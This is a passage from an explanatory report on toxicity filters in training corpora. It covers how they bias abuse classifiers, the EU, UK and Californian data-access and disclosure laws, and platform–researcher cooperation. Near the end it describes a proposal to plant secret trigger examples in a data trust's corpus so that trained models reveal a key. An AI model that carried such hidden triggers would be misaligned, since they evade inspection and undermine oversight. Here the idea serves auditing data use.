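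Documentation also leaves the job of removing harmful posts to whoever uses the corpus next. A large developer can read the documentation and choose which parts to leave out, but the housing office buys a finished classifier and usually has no such choice.

### Whom filters remove by mistake

Filters remove mentions of some groups more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how often filters removed mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The other four toxicity filters each removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, but Dolma's removed a larger share for Western women (0.9%) than for Western men (0.3%).

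These differences hardly change who appears in the corpus. Women accounted for 20.6% of the mentions of Westerners before the Shutterstock filter and 20.3% after it. The shortage of women in the original pages was a far bigger problem. Part of the gap comes from sentences about pornographic actors, which many developers would want to remove. The results may differ for people who are not famous enough to have a Wikidata entry.

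In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters and three guard models, which screen text when a chatbot is in use, on sentences from the same 2024 web crawl. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged.

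Removal can discard text that people think is worth keeping. The annotators wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical information, such as one about how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's filter had flagged, and 54 more because they expressed a political viewpoint. All four filters also failed to flag an advertisement for sexual webcam shows that an annotator wanted to remove.

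The 88.5% figure can't be treated as the filters' error rate across all the sentences they delete, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. Those sentences are more likely to be harmless than ones that every system flags. Also, only two students judged the sentences. They gave the same answer for 85% of them, but many of those matches could be due to chance, and their agreement score was a moderate 0.46.

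The students' standard was also lenient in places. One student would have kept an advertisement for "call girls" because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. A developer building a model for schools would probably delete it. Who should set the standard is a separate question from how accurately a filter applies it.

The audit's most striking figures on identity also need care. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, meaning people who are not transgender. But according to the paper, the researchers calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. On ordinary web pages, the same list removed only a few per cent of Stranisci and Hardmeier's mentions. (The published rates do not quite fit the description either. For cisgender mentions, the four filters'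 rates add up to 77%, but they should add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged by one of them.)

The choice of sentences for an audit can produce a large gap between two groups' published rates even if the list flags both groups' sentences at about the same rate overall. For example, an audit might include 50 of 1,000 web sentences about transgender people and 80 of 1,000 about cisgender people. At the published rates of 76.8% and 48.5%, the list would flag about 38 sentences from the first group and 39 from the second, nearly the same share of each 1,000.

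There is still good reason to suspect a real problem, because the Shutterstock list is full of sexual terms and all three guard models also flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. But the Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions less often (3.5% compared with 5.7%), and Dolma's filter showed only a small difference in the same direction. A developer could reduce the risk by choosing another filter or by checking what a word list deletes before using it.

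One of the four filters, HateBERT, is Google's BERT trained further on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. Developers usually want to delete such posts. In the audit, HateBERT flagged only about 0.1% of the sentences in most groups, so abusive training data did not make it flag too much. Deleting harmful posts everywhere would also create a practical difficulty, because researchers need examples of abuse to build detectors like HateBERT.

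### Keeping the posts but changing how a model learns from them

A developer can label toxic posts instead of deleting them. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this from earlier research. In one, the developer adds a toxicity score to each piece of training text. In the other, the developer adds a sentence labeling the text as toxic or not. Anyone using the model then begins the prompt with the label for harmless text. On the prompts about minorities and other groups, this lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On a second set of prompts, designed to provoke toxic replies, it lowered toxicity only slightly, from 31.2 without labels to 28.3 and 30.1.

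Labelling has the advantage that a friendly message in a dialect stays in the corpus even if the labelling software wrongly marks it as toxic. But the model may then learn that the dialect is toxic, which could be worse for a classifier than never seeing the message.

Rewriting harmful posts is another option. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method in which a small model trained on toxic text helps a larger one avoid toxic words while it rewrites a corpus. It reports that this greatly reduced toxicity in both the corpus and models trained on it, while preserving most of the meaning. This is useful for a chatbot, but a classifier trained on the rewritten corpus would learn from fewer examples of the abuse it has to recognise. Trhlik and colleagues' experience also suggests that polite wording may not remove much stereotyping.

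The most promising alternative for classifiers changes how much weight training gives each word. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) let a model read toxic words without rewarding it for predicting them. For example, if someone insults immigrants in a thread and another user replies, "That's a cruel thing to say," the model reads the whole thread but is trained to predict only the reply. To predict it well, the model has to recognise that the insult was cruel.

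Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss, which in this method has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{ordinary tokens}} \log p(x_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{toxic tokens}} f(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model assigned to token $x_i$ given the preceding tokens. In normal pretraining, $f(x_i)$ would also be $\log p(x_i)$, so predicting toxic words would lower the model's loss. Wang and colleagues instead tried setting $f(x_i)$ to 0, which stops toxic words from counting as prediction targets, and to $\log(1 - p(x_i))$, which penalises the model for predicting them.

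They tested both versions on Olmo-1B, a model pretrained on the filtered Dolma corpus. In the last four billion tokens of training, they replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. To see how well each model recognised toxicity, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations for 8,000 labelled comments and tested it on 2,000 others.

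The model trained without the toxic posts was the worst at recognising toxicity. Adding only the harmless sentences from the Reddit posts did not help, so the improvement came from the toxic content and not just from more Reddit text. Both new versions recognised toxicity better than a model trained on the same posts in the normal way, and they generated much less toxic text. The advantage remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions.

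A faulty filter can do more harm with the penalising version than with the ignoring version. If the filter wrongly marks a harmless sentence as toxic, the ignoring version still processes it as context but isn't trained to generate it, whereas the penalising version is trained to avoid generating it. Wang and colleagues found that the penalising version predicted non-toxic Reddit text less well than the ignoring version, probably because it had learned to avoid the style of Reddit posts in general. If a filter is known to make mistakes with dialects, ignoring the words it flags is therefore safer than penalising them.

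### What a classifier needs

Chatbots and classifiers both have to recognise abuse, but a chatbot also has to avoid writing it. The main reason for removing harmful posts, which is to prevent toxic output, therefore does not apply to the housing office's classifier, because it produces only a label or a score. The classifier should be judged on how well it tells threats from harmless messages and on whose messages it misclassifies.

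For recognising toxicity, the evidence favours keeping toxic posts in some form. Li's and Wang's teams both found that models did this better when trained on more toxic text, and both cite an earlier study by Longpre and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about filtered corpora. These improvements were in small models, though, and a classifier with plenty of labelled examples may gain little from extra toxic text in pretraining.

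None of these experiments measured false positive rates by group, which is the more important gap for harmful bias. Removal could help here even if the filter is fairly inaccurate. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences containing the word "gay", of which 300 are abusive. A filter removes 80% of the abusive sentences and wrongly removes 20% of the harmless ones. That leaves 60 abusive sentences and 560 harmless ones, so the abusive share falls from 30% to about 10%. But the filter has also removed 38% of all the sentences containing the word, including 140 harmless ones.

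Filtering could make the classifier fairer for some groups and less fair for others, depending on which of these changes matters more for each group. If a group is often insulted but also often discussed, the lower share of insults in the remaining text might outweigh the loss of harmless sentences. But if a dialect is already scarce in the corpus, removing a fifth of its speakers' harmless sentences could make the classifier worse at classifying what they write.

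Developers can correct a fine-tuned classifier more precisely through later training than by removing posts before pretraining. Dixon and colleagues, for example, added harmless passages to their labelled comments. A prompted classifier doesn't get this later training, so what developers remove from the pretraining corpus matters more. Steering has so far been shown to help with generated text, and it may not make a classifier fairer.

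Researchers could settle much of this with a modest amount of computing. Trhlik and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with more than 500 for a standard model. A team could train three small models: one on a full corpus, one on the same corpus without the toxic posts, and one that processes those posts without being trained to predict them. It could then build the same abuse classifier from each model and compare the false positives for every group.

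Keeping toxic posts in a separate, labelled collection gives a developer more options than deleting them. The developer can leave the collection out when training a chatbot and include it when training an abuse classifier. If a filter turns out to have removed thousands of harmless messages written in a dialect, the developer can also put them back before training the next model.

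## What the law requires of platforms and developers about data

A developer can keep harmful posts in a separate collection only if someone has identified them. Platforms' moderators have often identified them already. As of early December 2026, no EU, UK or Californian law on platforms or AI seems to require a platform to share what its moderators found when it licenses the posts.

The laws closest to this problem cover either the platform or the finished product. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses harm on large platforms and gives approved researchers access to some of the platforms' data. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some developers to check their training data for bias. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets.

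### How a vetted researcher gets data

Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vetted researchers can ask these services for data to study systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

Suppose a university team wants to know whether Instagram wrongly removes harmless posts about Roma people. It needs the removed posts, which outsiders can't see. The request has four steps:

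1. The team applies through an online portal, which the Commission launched when it adopted the detailed rules, according to the European Commission's *Delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The decision falls to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. For Meta, TikTok and X, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
2. The regulator vets the team. Its members must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The data must also be limited in scope and proportionate to the research, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains.
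3. If the regulator approves, it sends Meta a "reasoned request". Meta has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
4. The regulator decides on any such objection within another 15 days, and Meta then gives the team access on the terms in the request.

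The DSA dates from 2022, but this route took effect only in 2025 because it depended on a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) appeared in the Official Journal on 9 October 2025, and Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports that it took effect on 29 October. The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include archives of moderated content, which are probably the most useful records a platform holds for studying biased labels.

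Article 40(12) provides a simpler route to public posts. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, apply directly to the platform. *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) distinguishes both routes from Article 40(1), under which regulators demand data for their own supervision.

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hold back this research. The Commission has acted against some of them. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers. X's terms banned them from collecting public posts themselves, and its application process put up unnecessary obstacles. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made public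 data too hard to get. These actions concerned public posts, so they are weak evidence of how platforms will respond to requests for removed posts.

### Does harm in training data count as a systemic risk?

Researchers may use Article 40 only to study systemic risks in the EU and what platforms do about them. The DSA's list of risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. The risk must come from the design, functioning or use of the service.

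The Instagram study fits easily because it concerns discrimination by the platform's own moderation. Its results would also help developers. If it showed that Instagram had wrongly removed 20% of the posts about Roma people in a sample, a developer would know not to train a classifier on those removals as examples of abuse. A study of Grok's replies on X would probably fit too, since Grok is part of the service.

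A study of the housing office's classifier is much harder to fit under the DSA, because the harm happens in an office with no connection to the platform, perhaps years after someone wrote the posts. A researcher could argue that copying posts to train a model is a use of the service, but lawmakers were plainly thinking of problems such as disinformation campaigns, and a cautious regulator might well refuse. A team interested in training data would do better to propose a study of harm on the platform and draw lessons for developers afterwards.

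Even then, the team could publish its findings but probably could not give developers a corrected set of posts, because the law lets the team use the data only for the approved research. Reddit, the platform whose posts appear most often in open training corpora, is not on the Commission's list of very large platforms (Burnat and Davidson, 2025, *The Accountability Paradox*), so researchers have no right to its data under Article 40.

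### The UK

The UK has no equivalent right in force under its main platform law, the Online Safety Act. Burnat and Davidson describe the Act as encouraging researcher access with limited enforcement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to create such a right through regulations. Unless they use that power, a British researcher who wants removed posts can get them only if the platform agrees to share them.

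### Less access for researchers, more for AI companies

In an audit covering 2018 to 2024, Burnat and Davidson of the University of Bath compared what four companies offered researchers before and after the companies restricted their programming interfaces.

| Platform | Earlier access | Access at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Up to 10 million posts a month for approved academics | $100 a month for 10,000 posts, or $5,000 for a million |
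| Reddit | No limit | 100 free requests a minute, or $0.24 per 1,000 requests |
| Meta | 200 requests an hour | A research library, free to approved academics |
| TikTok | None | A research interface for selected projects |

X's prices make some earlier research impractical to repeat. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected 85.4 million tweets for their 2017 hate-speech dataset. At X's rate of $5,000 a month for a million posts, the same collection would take just over seven years and cost about $427,000.

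Reddit's price is less clearly an obstacle. Burnat and Davidson estimate that a typical research project would make 50 million requests a year and pay $12,000. But Reddit allows 100 free requests a minute, so a program running continuously could make 52.6 million a year without paying. The limits on older posts and on who qualifies probably matter more. Reddit launched a separate programme for researchers in late 2023, and about 34% of the applications whose outcomes became public succeeded. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that researchers who publicise an outcome may not be typical.

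All four companies gave commercial partners much wider access over the same period. Reddit, for example, licensed its posts to OpenAI while charging researchers for heavy use. None of the research programmes gave access to removed posts or moderators' reasons for removing them, so outsiders could not check whether a platform's labels were biased.

Burnat and Davidson go further and argue that platforms restrict researchers as they adopt more AI. They match eight AI launches to restrictions that came at about the same time, but some of the matches are weak. They put the gap between X's launch of Grok and the end of free access at under three months, though X ended free access in February 2023 and launched Grok in November. They also count X's 2021 academic programme as a restriction, although it provided the generous earlier access shown in the table above. Large platforms launch AI features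 so often that almost any restriction will fall close to a launch.

Their compliance scores for Article 40, which average 32% across the eight social media services, have problems too. They score Article 40(1) as a provision on researcher access, but it concerns regulators' requests. They also treat Article 40(6) as a rule about historical data, when it covers how a platform asks to change a request. And because the audit ended ten months before the vetted route opened, it can't show how well that route works. The prices and the commercial deals are much stronger evidence than the scores.

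### Privacy, scraping and cost

Privacy became platforms' main reason for restricting researchers' access to data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Platforms also say that people could use research access for surveillance, harassment or mass scraping, that providing it costs money, and that the platforms could be liable for a leak.

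Burnat and Davidson reply that commercial partners create the same risks and still get more data. This shows that privacy concerns don't stop platforms from sharing when they have a reason to, but not that sharing with researchers is safe. A leak from a university would hurt users just as much as one from an AI company. The cost argument is weaker, since platforms already run the same kind of service for paying customers.

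Technical safeguards could address part of the privacy problem. With differential privacy, a researcher asks for totals and the platform adds random noise to the answers. The noise limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a given answer:

$$P(\text{answer with Anna's data}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{answer without Anna's data})$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ protects Anna better. Burnat and Davidson suggest values from 1 to 10. At 1, including Anna's data can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely. At 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is hardly a guarantee. They also warn that the noise can hide small effects in minority groups, often the very effects that bias researchers are looking for.

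Researchers need individual posts, rather than totals, to tell whether a moderator misread a friendly message. A secure enclave would let them analyze those posts. They would send an analysis program to a protected computer that holds the posts, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Burnat and Davidson guess that building an enclave would cost $2 million to $5 million.

The Better Access framework, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in 2025, proposes minimum standards for access to public data. It concentrates on influential material, such as posts that reach large audiences and posts by politicians. That focus suits research on elections better than research on training data, because a model can learn as much from a post with few readers as from one with millions.

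Some researchers avoid the interfaces and scrape public posts themselves, but they risk being sued. X sued two non-profits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech. In autumn 2026, appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's attempt to revive its claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One judge doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information.

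### What the AI Act will require of developers

The AI Act places its main data duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. Article 10 requires the provider to record where the training data came from, examine the data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and suited to the setting where people will use the system.

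Whether a public body's classifier counts as high-risk depends on its use. The Act's list includes systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits and essential services, help examine asylum and visa applications, estimate whether someone will commit a crime, or help judges apply the law. ICE's retired Hurricane Score, which rated how likely people were to evade the authorities, would probably have counted as high-risk if an EU agency had used it.

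If the housing office were in the EU, a classifier that decided who was eligible for housing assistance would be high-risk under the Act. The classifier that sorts its inbox probably would not be, because it decides only how soon a clerk reads a message. Yet a three-week delay might matter more to a tenant with no heating than many of the decisions on the Act's high-risk list. The Act also exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A vendor could argue that software for summarising care records is preparatory, even though a care manager may rely on the summary.

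Prompted classifiers, which tend to keep a pretrained model's biases, may also escape most of Article 10. If a provider builds a system without training a model, the article's data rules apply only to the test data. A company that writes a prompt for someone else's model could argue that it has trained no model.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under this law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up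 national authorities.

A vendor that sells even one copy of a classifier before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it changes the design significantly. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires existing systems meant for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. In 2028, a benefits office could therefore buy a classifier whose vendor has never checked the training data for bias.

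The European Union also made it easier to test for bias. Comparing error rates between ethnic or religious groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU data-protection law tightly restricts the use of that information. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The regulation cites tools that assess applications for public permits and licences as an example of where bias can do harm.

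The housing office could rely on this exception to test its inbox classifier, even though the classifier is not high-risk. It would first have to show that made-up or anonymised data would not be enough, and it would have to delete the sensitive information once it had corrected the bias. It could not let anyone else see that information, so it could not send the records to a university or back to the platform. The new exception does not require the office to run the test.

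### Public summaries of training data

A second set of duties covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 53 of the Act requires anyone who puts such a model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, notes that most governments had issued only ethical guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI when the EU chose binding rules.

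The official form, which xAI filled in for Grok 4.5, covers copyright and the removal of illegal content but not bias. The completed form shows that Grok's training data included X posts, but not whether xAI checked how those posts portray people.

California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets before they release a system or substantially change it (*Civil Code section 3111*). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether and why it cleaned them. The information on cleaning could reveal that a developer had used a toxicity filter, but not whose writing the filter removed by mistake.

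The law has large gaps for public bodies. It covers generative systems available to the public in California, so it may not cover a classifier that only produces a score or that a vendor sells only to government offices. It also exempts defence and national-security systems that only a federal agency can use. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found that OpenAI and xAI had both described their data in very broad groups, such as public internet data. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

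### xAI's challenge in California

xAI sued California in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. Its main argument is that the First Amendment protects it from having to speak about how it builds Grok. It also argues that the state is trying to influence Grok's opinions by targeting the data.

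In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" as evidence of the state's motive, but the judge noted that it came from a trade-union federation that supported the bill, not from legislators or the bill itself. He saw the summaries the law requires as product information that helps customers choose between models. On that view, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary, which is easier for the state to meet than the test xAI wanted.

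The judge ruled against xAI but thought the company still had a "distinct possibility" of winning, and that the evidence might yet show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. That concern is fair, because the published summaries are vague. More detailed summaries would be more useful to customers, but they would also strengthen the trade-secret argument.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit court heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI, one judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, and the court had not ruled by 28 November. The law stays in force in the meantime. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could help its rivals. That seems hard to square with its EU summary, which already tells them that it trains on X posts.

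The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws meant to give people accurate information about products. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers and two organisations told the court that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic facts about its data. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts say that a broad decision for xAI might undo other AI transparency laws.

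### Nobody has to warn the buyer

Suppose a very large platform closes a forum because its users abused Roma people. A year later, the platform licenses its archive, including that forum, to a developer. The developer trains a classifier on the archive, and a benefits office uses the classifier to assess applications.

Under the DSA, the platform must assess and reduce the risk of hate speech on its own service. Closing the forum may be all that the law requires. The DSA does not require the platform to tell the developer which posts came from the forum.

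From December 2027, the AI Act will require the classifier's provider to look for bias in the archive. But Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to a fixed list of parties, beginning with the providers of AI systems and general-purpose models. A company that only supplies posts is not on the list. Article 25, in its 2024 wording, comes closest to covering such a company. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it to agree in writing on what information the supplier will share. The article does not mention datasets, and a platform could argue that its posts are raw material and not a component.

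The Act does require the maker of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on the model what type of data was used, where it came from and how it was selected. The maker must record its methods for detecting bias in a separate file, which regulators receive only if they ask for it. Makers of most open models are exempt from both duties. A platform company that builds its own model, such as Meta, has the same duties as any other developer, but it need not pass on its moderation records.

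A public body may still be responsible for checking software for bias when the vendor won't disclose its training data. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against South Wales Police over its use of face-recognition software. The force had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found no clear evidence of bias, but it held that British equality law required the force to make its own checks and that the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse it from doing so. US federal purchasing rules, by contrast, don't require vendors of language models to disclose where their data came from.

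A developer that wants to know about the closed forum therefore has to ask the platform for that information in their contract, and the benefits office has to ask the developer.

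## Should platforms and researchers limit harmful training data together?

A platform can tell developers what its moderators know about its posts even where no law requires it, but platforms and researchers have tried very little of this. Two projects come close. Researchers in India asked members of the public to label political tweets, and the non-profit LAION worked with child-protection organisations to remove links to illegal images from its largest dataset. No social platform was a partner in either project, so they show how such work could be done but not whether platforms would join.

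### A training set labelled by the public in India

The Indian pilot belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative. Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) describe its second year in *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*. They object that each platform trains its moderation classifiers on a private set of examples. Outsiders can't see how a company defines hate speech in practice, and a region with few labelled examples ends up with several small datasets instead of one large one. They propose a single training set for each region, labelled by a representative sample of the public and used by every platform there.

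Annotators in the pilot chose whether a platform should remove a tweet, downrank it (show it to fewer people), leave it alone or uprank it, instead of judging whether it was hateful. The researchers wanted them to weigh free speech against harm for each label.

The team collected tweets about the 2019 national elections and the 2022 state elections. Ten people labelled about 1,000 of them in 2023. In 2024, 17 people labelled another 333, and each of these tweets received at least 11 labels. Twenty people also labelled 355 political memes. The table sorts the 2024 items by the widest gap between any two annotators' labels and leaves out 15 tweets and nine memes that most annotators found unclassifiable.

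| Widest gap between two labels | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 27 |
| One step | 36 | 19 |
| Two steps | 134 | 93 |
| Three steps ("remove" and "uprank") | 109 | 207 |

For about a third of the tweets and 60% of the memes, at least one person wanted to remove what another wanted to promote. This measure exaggerates the division because one careless click among 17 can make an otherwise unanimous tweet count as a three-step disagreement. It would also rise with more annotators.

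The researchers then trained three classifiers, first on 7,553 tweets from an existing Indian hate-speech dataset and then on their own labels. The best, a version of RoBERTa, predicted the correct action out of four 78% of the time, and 82% of the time when the researchers merged the actions into two. They call the results promising, which is hard to judge because they don't report how often a classifier would be right if it always chose the most common label. They also don't report error rates by religion, caste or language, so the pilot didn't test whether public labelling makes a classifier fairer.

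A second exercise tried to measure how hateful each tweet was. Twenty-five people looked at 290 pairs of tweets and picked the more hateful one in each. The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every tweet a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ seems more hateful than } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

If one tweet has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, people should pick the first 75% of the time. For ten tweets that annotators compared in every combination, the scores agreed fairly well with the earlier labels (a correlation of 0.64). For pairs drawn at random from the whole collection, the correlation was 0.02, because most tweets appeared in only one or a few comparisons. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten tweets but 499,500 for 1,000, so a larger project could not compare everything.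 Another version of the model reached a correlation of 0.92, but it used the earlier labels as its starting point, so the agreement is partly circular.

Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that a larger study of tweets is worth doing. It would need a much broader group of labellers. Of the 17 people who labelled tweets in 2024, 12 were men, 14 were Hindu, 10 came from West Bengal, and all had a degree or were studying for one.

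### Removing known illegal images from LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 1,008 working links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Some of the material came from mainstream social media sites, according to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. LAION withdrew the dataset and spent the next eight months cleaning it.

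LAION compared hashes of its images with lists of hashes kept by child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so LAION could find matches without opening any picture. It already had the hashes of its images because researchers had calculated them in 2023 to stop people from tampering with the dataset.

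| Supplier | Image hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel, Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all. More than half were probably dead already. Human Rights Watch separately supplied 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. LAION removed them all, though it could confirm this for only some of them.

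LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to illegal images, but this holds only for images its partners already knew about. Most of the hashes also require an exact match, so they miss cropped or resized copies. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, the Stanford study that led to the clean-up, used a wider range of methods, including hashes that tolerate small changes and searches for similar images. 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse* quotes a warning that there is "no guarantee all of them are out".

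Illegal images are unusually easy to agree on because a law defines them, trained analysts have checked many of them, and hardly anyone thinks a dataset should keep them. After talking to Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, LAION said European law required it to delete them immediately. An image on the list is also harmful wherever it appears.

A stereotype is usually a pattern across many items, such as captions that are each accurate but together mention crime too often for one group, so there is no single file to put on a list. An organisation could instead set a target for the whole collection, but people would have to agree on the right proportions.

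LAION had a milder version of this problem. After matching the hashes, it removed every pair that had both a very high score for sexual content and a suspicious keyword in its text. This removed about 65 million pairs, roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash, and most of them were presumably lawful. The lists identified the known images to remove, but for everything else LAION had to rely on a classifier and choose a threshold.

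### A public data trust

A more ambitious proposal would put training data under public control. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust, whose trustees would manage data on the public's behalf. The trust would scrape the web, license the results to commercial developers and take a share of their revenue. It would also seek users' data from companies such as Google and Meta, either by asking users to transfer it or through a law requiring the companies to hand it over.

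The proposal is mostly about power and money, but part of it concerns harmful data. The trust would document what it collected. It would keep risky material, such as violent images, in a separate set because developers need it to build filters. A panel that included people from marginalised communities would supervise these choices, and the trust would publish its reasons for them.

The hard part is checking that developers use only the trust's data. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret examples in it, so that a model trained on the data would answer a particular question with a secret key. That would show that a developer had used the trust's data, but not that it had used nothing else. To check that, the developer would give the trust saved copies of the model from different points in training, and the trust would repeat some of the training steps between them to see whether it got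 the same result.

Chan and colleagues don't know whether anyone can plant keys that are both reliable and hard to detect. They also acknowledge that repeating parts of the training would be expensive, and that a company running its models on its own computers could secretly train the approved model further. They worry that companies or governments could capture the trust, for example if a government pressed it to release data for an intelligence agency's model.

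This seems far more elaborate than necessary for harmful bias alone. A smaller body could hold only labels, documentation and moderation records. Developers would use them because they were helpful, so nobody would have to prove that a company had trained on nothing else.

### The argument for cooperation

The case for platforms helping to limit harmful data has five premises:

1. Data from platforms make some classifiers unfair to some groups.
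2. The developers and public bodies that use the data cannot fully repair this later.
3. Platforms know things about their posts that nobody else knows.
4. Sharing this knowledge would reduce harm at an acceptable cost.
5. Platforms have reason to share it, or governments can oblige them to.

### Do platform data cause the unfairness?

Critics can say that most of the bias comes from the examples a developer chooses for the final task. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found support for this by repeating much of Steed and colleagues' work with another model, BERT. The three researchers, who work at the bank Wells Fargo, also found that altering the pretrained model hardly changed the bias, and then tried a new repair. From the online biographies that trained their occupation classifier, they removed the 75 words that BERT associated most closely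 with "he" and "she". This reduced the gender gap for every occupation. (Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies did nothing, presumably because the words still gave the gender away.)

But the labeled examples for the final task are often platform posts too, as in the Twitter datasets. The platform had context that could have improved the labels, even though it didn't choose them.

Baksi and colleagues' results are also consistent with pretraining contributing to the bias. As in Steed and colleagues' experiment, deleting identity words from labelled comments removed the bias only when the model had no pretraining. In prompted classifiers, Sivakumar and colleagues found that biases before and after prompting were correlated at 0.98 or more for age, at least 0.69 for religion and at least 0.42 for nationality. They note that these correlations do not prove causation.

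The evidence supports the premise that social-media training data can bias classifiers, but it is stronger for labelled posts than for platform text in a general corpus. Partisan news text biased Feng and colleagues' classifiers about as much as partisan Reddit text did, so an agreement that covered only platforms would miss a lot of biased data.

### Can developers repair the damage themselves?

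Developers who can fix a classifier afterwards need less help from platforms, and later repairs do work to some extent. Adding harmless examples to the labelled comments helped in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Prompted models also show signs of improvement, which are easy to miss because the usual evidence of bias transfer is a correlation. If a prompt halved every bias in a model, the old and new biases would still be perfectly correlated.

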